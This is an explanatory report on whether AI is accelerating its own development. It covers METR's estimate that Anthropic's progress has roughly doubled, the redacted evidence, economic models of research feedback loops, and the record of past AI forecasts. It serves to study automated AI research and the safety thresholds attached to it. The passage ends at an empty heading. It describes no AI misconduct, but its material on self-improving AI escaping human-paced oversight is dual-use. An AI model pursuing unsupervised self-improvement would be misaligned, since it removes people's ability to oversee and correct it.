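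The public evidence rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index treats a model's result on a benchmark as depending on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be placed on the same scale, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

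| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, like the Elo ratings of chess programs. If a point near the top of the scale represents only two thirds as much improvement as a point lower down, a measured speed-up of 1.9 is really about 1.3.

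Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case part of the speed-up is not real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's recent models look weaker by comparison than they are.

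Toby Ord prefers 1.4 for a different reason. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Ord's argument that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump makes the line after October 2025 much less steep. METR's answer depends on later models that the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Their scores made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, though three models over a few months is a small sample.

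Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. It reported 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

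### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, so if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

Most of its reasons for the 80 percent are secret, and Anthropic's staff disagreed. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The timing is some evidence that AI contributed, since the faster trend began around when Claude could first write code by itself for hours, but Anthropic was changing in other ways during the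 same months.

In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, for much the same reasons it had distrusted the earlier survey. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows how the answers could still be consistent with progress only doubling. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the secret evidence.

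Progress in AI comes from training compute and better algorithms, and only the improvement in algorithms has sped up. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

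Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so with the same compute, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. To go three times as fast, a company needs nine times the labour. This corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the feedback model. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times the labour.

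Ten is close to the twelve that the staff reported, but the match depends on using a square root in the calculation. If labour counted for 70 percent and experiments for 30 percent, threefold progress in algorithms would need less than five times the labour. The calculation therefore shows that the staff's answers are possible, but it gives little independent reason to believe them.

People still direct most of this work. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

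### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

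Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

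METR had some independence, since it accepted no payment for the work, only free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders who trust METR have good reason to take the doubling seriously, but they can't reproduce it from public information.

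### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at twice the ordinary pace of progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, and that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic compares this pace with both the fastest extended progress it made before AI contributed much and the pace it would expect without AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

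Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in its public risk report of August 2026. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned the other way. In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

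By 2 November, Anthropic was warning future shareholders that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it told them it had. Zinner points out that this determination rests on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and McCandlish's promised analysis had not appeared.

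These statements conflict less than they seem to. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes every figure Anthropic has published since the summer, and the September finding concerned a doubling that had already been sustained, while the November one includes a forecast. All the figures indicate that progress on the index has sped up, probably by a factor close to two. They aren't precise enough to show whether the factor has passed two, because the choice of scale alone can change the estimate by more than the difference in dispute.

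### Research questions that agents could not answer

A different kind of test produced a much less impressive result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors examined the results and rejected both of the agents' attempts. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

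Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge a machine's work harshly when it answers their own question differently. Anthropic's researchers also had stronger models by October. Still, one would expect this pattern from how these agents learn. Training rewards code that runs and passes its tests, and the agents wrote such code. They have no automatic check for whether an experiment answers the question or whether a sceptical colleague would accept the conclusion.

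The study is compatible with METR's estimate, because METR measured a whole company in which people choose the questions and judge the answers. An agent that can't finish a project alone can still save its user days of programming. In Anthropic's index, work that Claude "leads" still has human supervision, so Anthropic isn't claiming that Claude already does a quarter of the research independently. That claim would be harder to reconcile with the study.

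Kirgis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that open-ended research has sped up as much as the index has. The index's benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, the kind developers train their models on, and METR acknowledges that the index may therefore overstate the acceleration. But benchmarks can also miss progress. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in mathematics scores, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

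## Whether the feedback will strengthen or fade

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled covers one company over about a year. An intelligence explosion would require each gain to keep producing further gains. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues argued that this could happen, supporting Good's argument. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped build the field, and two leaders at its largest companies, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

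### The case for an explosion

The argument starts from copying. A company that has trained one AI system to do expert research can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate the number by dividing the tokens a company can generate in a day by the tokens needed for one researcher's day of work. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. Models that worked for up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks used about 500,000 each, so the result is

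10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an expert system would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would switch all the computing power that now runs its models to research. The figure of 500,000 tokens also comes from models that were not yet experts. But even if an expert system had to reason a hundred times longer, there would still be 200,000 automated researchers.

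These AI researchers would then make the software more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers in roughly eight months to two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Better chips account for part of the fall in price, so software improvements alone would take longer.

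Chan and colleagues name four things that could stop the loop: good ideas may run out, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take a long time. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. News coverage could make their claim sound firmer than it is. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that in their view self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later adds that they consider it far from certain.

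### How quickly good ideas run out

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up when r, the returns to research, is above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for Epoch AI in three subfields of AI research. They compared past gains in training efficiency (reductions in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability) with the growth of research labour. They measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield.

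The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. This favours acceleration, but only the last interval excludes values below 1, at which the feedback would fade.

Chan and colleagues work out what the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, would mean after full automation. Each doubling of software quality would take 2^(1.01 − 1.40) ≈ 0.76 times as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, as it does now, the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

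The value of λ is suspicious, because λ cannot exceed 1 in Jones's theory. If λ is set to 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months, which is slower but still an explosion. At r = 0.38, the bottom of the widest interval, there is no explosion. With β at 1.01, the second doubling then takes 54 percent longer than the first, and the third takes longer still.

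The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump from adding millions of automated researchers to a few thousand human ones.

Existing estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as research labour, so some of the progress credited to ideas may have depended on having more chips. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower than the historical figures. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, such as better use of tools. Counting authors could bias the result in either direction, because people in neighbouring fields also contribute. Economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than in an intelligence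 explosion.

Thorstad sees a reason for doubt in the falling productivity of research in other fields. Each inflation-adjusted billion dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and companies made up for it with far more people and money.

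These cases show that ideas get harder to find, which means β is above 0, but they don't show that r is below 1. In one of Thorstad's own examples, chips, returns were very high even as research productivity fell. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. To offset an eighteen-fold fall in productivity, research input had to grow about eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. Twenty-one doublings of output for four of input gives an r of about 5. That figure counts spending on equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower, and it may not apply to software.

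His doubts about measurement are harder to answer. He mentions a claim that the intelligence of artificial agents grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be true. Computing capacity can grow that much without comparable growth in what machines understand. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord similarly notes that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", with more and more researchers of the same ability. He regards this as a rough lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

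Better estimates of r require figures that only the companies have. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The clearest evidence that r is above 1 would be a company's software repeatedly doubling in efficiency while its stock of chips stayed about the same, with each doubling taking less than twice the research effort of the last.

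### Whether more researchers need more chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If thinking can't replace experiments, a company with millions of automated researchers might leave most of them waiting for chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour L and compute K both start at 1 and matter equally, a standard formula for research output is

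output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how much output grows if labour increases and compute stays the same.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

At σ = 1, the formula reduces to the square root that Cotra used to interpret the Anthropic staff poll. When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise output only up to a limit, and at σ = 0.5 that limit is double the original output. The value of σ can therefore matter much more than whether a company has two million or two hundred million automated researchers.

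In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on AI research to study whether limits on compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on how large experiments have to be. Suppose a convincing test of an idea takes 1 percent of the compute of a leading training run. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company uses the same chips to train a more capable model, and a test at 1 percent of the new scale needs as many chips as the old test did. The chips for one training run are therefore only ever enough for a hundred tests, however efficient the software becomes. If experiments have to grow in this way, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion.

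If experiments can instead stay at the old scale, each doubling of efficiency halves the compute an experiment needs, so the company can run twice as many. The feedback loop then increases the number of experiments as well as the number of automated researchers.

There is evidence for both possibilities. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller training runs, which showed how informative small experiments can be. But the transformer's advantage is much smaller in small runs, so a company that relied on them might have underrated one of the field's most valuable ideas. Automated researchers might find better ways to predict large results from small ones. Companies could help settle the question by recording the size of the experiments that led them to adopt each new method. Compute is probably a serious bottleneck if that size stays at the same share of their largest training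 runs over several generations of models, but probably not if the share keeps falling.

Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of text on the Internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can still learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, as in programming. Much of AI research is programming, so the feedback might continue there. In biology, checking an answer can require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce AI systems that are far better at writing software and only a little better at biology.

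### Tasks that are hard to automate

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days remain, so the project is at most ten times as fast. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If 90 percent of the work is automated (s = 0.9), making that part ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 5.3. Making it a hundred times as fast gives 9.2, and no further improvement can bring the total above 10. Raising the automated share to 99 percent lifts this limit to 100. Automating the last 9 percentage points therefore raises the limit tenfold, as much as automating the first 90 percent did, and the feedback fades if AI systems stop taking over new tasks.

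In a July 2026 paper, Tom Davidson and three co-authors modelled a world in which AI automates research on both software and hardware. They found that it is mathematically possible for growth to explode if automation advances fast enough, even while some tasks are not yet automated. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

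In some situations, AI systems are already more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, even though choosing which ideas to pursue seems like a task that would stay difficult. One automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

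Some evidence also suggests that people will be needed for some time. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also failed to answer open research questions. AI systems can apparently do some of every kind of research work, but not reliably enough for people to leave it to them.

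A company could learn more from the hours people still spend on a typical project than from the share of work that AI does. If those hours keep falling with each new model, the limit on how much AI can speed up projects is still rising. If they stop falling while the models get better at everything else, the work that people still do is the bottleneck.

### How long each cycle takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous. Ord instead counts separate trips around the loop and calls the time each one takes the generation time. He proves that growth reaches a mathematical singularity only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit.

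If successive trips around the feedback loop take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, they take 24 months in total, so even a small, constant improvement per trip produces a singularity. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth trip taking 12/n months, the trips also shrink toward zero, but their total grows forever, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. A singularity therefore depends much more on how quickly the trips shorten than on how much each one achieves.

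Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero. An AI system might redesign the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but a better method of initial training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Such quick redesigns soon stop yielding improvements if nothing else changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, never changed its language model.

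He thinks a plausible explosion would have four phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It accelerates as machines take over and shorten the cycle. Once the cycle is as short as it can get, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally it levels off as AI approaches some limit.

Progress in the third phase could be extremely fast even though growth no longer accelerates. If every trip doubles software quality, shortening the trip from three months to one raises annual growth from 16-fold to 4,096-fold. Shorter trips would probably achieve less, so the real increase would be smaller. But ruling out a singularity clearly doesn't rule out an explosion in which years of progress take months.

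Much depends on how long it takes to train a new model. Daniel Eth and Davidson, at Forethought, considered AI systems that repeatedly speed up the training of their successors, but did not suggest this could continue indefinitely. Companies can also keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how much such methods can improve a model.

Ord recommends asking companies to report their generation times. If initial training keeps getting shorter and each new model improves by at least as much as the last, the loop is still in its accelerating phase. He warns against using METR's time horizon for this. It would become infinite if a model did every task of the kind METR uses with perfect reliability, even if the model still lacked creativity or needed far more examples than a person to learn something new.

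### Sixty years without an explosion

Some critics think the historical record already shows that the feedback fades. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that in the sixty years since Good's article there have been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. He adds that experiments in self-improvement make small gains for one or two cycles and then stall, and that people devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He also sees diminishing returns. Annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

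The test scores are poor evidence because GPT-4 had already scored 86.4 percent by March 2023, which left less than 14 points to gain. El Louadi also presents a graph in which AI progress follows a smooth line with no sign of acceleration. But he calculated that line from the growth in training compute and the scaling law of 2020, so it could not have shown any acceleration caused by better algorithms.

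His statement about self-improvement experiments was too strong even when he made it in November 2025. Six months earlier, the Darwin Gödel Machine had more than doubled its score over 80 rounds. Since then, AI systems have taken on much more of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI. But his central observation still holds, because nobody has shown a system that keeps designing better successors without human help. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable.

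The sixty years provide little evidence about whether the feedback will strengthen or fade, because for most of that time machines did almost none of the research and there was no loop to observe. A few years in which AI does most of the research would be far more informative.

Thorstad makes a more careful argument from history. He accepts that an explosion is physically possible, but thinks that people who predict sustained accelerating growth need unusually strong evidence, because such growth is rare and tends to level off. That is a fair requirement for anyone who expects machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It has less force against Chan and colleagues' weaker claim, which would still be true if the acceleration soon ended.

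### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. They represent AI progress as a network of causes and effects. For each loop, they multiply together the strengths (elasticities) of its links.

The feedback model gives a simple example with two links. Suppose that each time software quality doubles, research effort grows by a factor of 2^ε. With full automation ε (epsilon) is 1, because twice the efficiency means twice the researchers. With partial automation it is lower. The second link is r, and progress accelerates without outside help only if

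ε × r > 1

If r = 1.4, the feedback strengthens only if ε is above 0.71, so each doubling of software quality must increase research effort by at least 64 percent. If it increases research effort by only 30 percent, ε is about 0.38 and r × ε is 0.53. AI then still speeds up research, but the growth rate falls over time unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. Their result is not fully independent of the earlier estimates, because Whitfill worked on this paper, the estimates of r and the compute study, and Wu worked on two of the three.

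The finding is compatible with METR's later estimate for Anthropic. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in staff or training compute, and Anthropic has been adding both. Whitfill and Cunningham (METR, 2026) complain that different definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion. METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up suggests that the first link is getting stronger, but it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic stopped buying chips.

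Benchmarks can't show whether the feedback will strengthen or fade. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. A company could measure the first link more directly by giving similar research teams the same number of chips and different generations of its models. If each doubling of software quality increases a team's output by a larger percentage than the last, ε is rising. The company would then need a good estimate of r to know how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

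## How the forecasts and the histories have held up

Nobody can yet measure the returns to research well enough to say whether the feedback will strengthen, so people also argue from the record. Doubters cite old predictions of human-level AI that failed, while others cite recent progress that came sooner than experts expected. Many on both sides also assume that symbolic AI, machine learning and deep learning came one after another, each an advance on the last.

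### The dated forecasts

The table lists the best-known forecasts and how they stood in November 2026.

| Forecast | What would happen | By when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1968 | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, though a person had posed it |
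| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1962 | An intelligence explosion | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | Researchers substantially solve the problem of creating AI | Within a generation | Not within 30 years |
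| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | A machine has average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Did not happen, and Minsky denied the quotation |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers match the brain's speed | The 2020s | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain's speed | About 2023 | Missed by a factor of roughly 100, on his estimate |
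| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open, though language models have passed short versions |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | About 2045 | Open |

The chess and theorem forecasts came true about thirty years late, without the general intelligence that many people had expected with them. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes a recollection that the field's young founders thought understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. Deep Blue played great chess without anyone gaining that understanding.

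Good kept moving his date, and each time it was 16 to 24 years away. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he put the intelligence explosion in 1978, and in 1970 he put the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994.

Forecasts of computing speed did better. In 2023 a graphics card costing roughly $1,000 could do about 10¹⁴ simple operations a second, which is Moravec's figure for the brain. Kurzweil's baseline for 2005 was 50 billion for the same price, so speed per dollar grew about 2,000-fold in 18 years. It doubled about every 20 months, not every year as he had assumed. At that pace, a $1,000 computer would reach his figure for the brain, 10¹⁶, in about 2034. But a computer with that graphics card did not have human intelligence, so a correct hardware forecast did not predict when human-level AI would arrive.

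### How optimistic the early researchers were

Muehlhauser went back to the original texts and found it exaggerated to say that the whole field expected thinking machines within a couple of decades, as the failures of the 1960s are commonly taken to show. He agrees that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that Simon, Minsky and Good were too optimistic. But some of the quotations cited for the broader claim are weaker evidence than they look.

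Simon's line about machines doing "any work that a man can do" comes from a passage about the division of labour. He expected people to keep many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with people face to face, because machines would have a smaller advantage there. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This defence seems only partly right, since Simon did say that machines would be technically able to do all the work. He used economics only to predict who would do it.

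The 1970 *Life* article is even less reliable. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot it describes, said that the reporter never saw a demonstration and that many of the quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no such remark by McCarthy from before 1977, so Minsky may have been remembering a later opinion.

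Other leading scientists were sceptical. Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

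A 1972 poll is better evidence than any of these remarks. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field were asked when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27 percent of those who answered said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. The largest group was therefore predicting a date after 2022. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, judges that these experts did pretty well. But the poll took place near the end of the optimistic period, and opinion may have been different in 1960.

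Researchers also did not treat every boom as a sign that human-level AI was near. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolate computing power. The collection is incomplete, though, because it omits Solomonoff's 1985 timetable.

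### "Always twenty years away"

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of past forecasts. It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, or the year given a 50 percent chance if a forecaster named one.

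The forecasts disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Of the 62 labelled expert, 21 predicted that AI was 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

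Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from amateurs, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet never divided people into experts and non-experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures.

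| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These data do show a preference for dates about twenty years away, but it is strongest among people who had chosen to work on general AI or write about it. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 forecasts in a cleaned-up version of the data came from the field's founders, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also cautions that the pattern rests on limited data.

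If people always say AI is "twenty years" away, their answer contains no information about when it will arrive. Even then, the pattern would not show that AI is far off, because the last group to say it could still be right.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

Forecasts that underestimate progress have become common since about 2015. When AlphaGo beat a professional at Go, experts had thought such a program was at least a decade away. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, most experts were also surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

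*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey from the largest series of such surveys. It asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. The corresponding year had been 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

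AI already seems to be ahead of some of the survey's forecasts for single tasks. Respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but by 2026 AI systems had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, which is a higher standard than most of those problems meet. Respondents also expected AI to need 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. An AI-written paper has since passed review for a workshop, but the open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed.

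Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. An accurate forecast of next year's benchmark scores therefore does little to help choose between short and long timelines.

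The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew a correction over a figure of 23 percent for "rapid" progress by 2030. The figure was the experts' estimate of what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario was the closest match, but readers could take it as the chance of that outcome.

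### What AI researchers think of the explosion argument

Researchers have assessed Good's argument three times in the same survey series. In the survey's version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Within five years, this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. Respondents rate how likely this argument is to be "broadly correct".

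| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| Median chance that the argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Median chance of explosive progress within 2 years of human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Median chance of explosive progress within 30 years of it | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In each version of the survey, only a random part of the sample received these questions, so the numbers of respondents are far below 2,778. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect a rapid explosion but took the possibility seriously.

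The answer stayed the same even though the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer. The answer categories are 20 points wide, so they could hide some change. The question also assumes that AI already does nearly all the research. GPT-4 was evidence that this condition might be met sooner, but only weak evidence about what would happen after that.

Respondents to the survey also estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they were right, adding automated researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than Good's argument requires. But suspiciously many people answered 0 or 100 percent, so some probably misunderstood the question.

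In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research. They disagreed widely about when it would come and how fast it would be. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that improves itself with little human help. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 percent thought such AI already existed, 21.4 percent expected it within two years, and 2.9 percent thought it would never exist. The sample is small, and those who thought it already existed may have been thinking of what companies already do with their coding agents.

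### Current timelines

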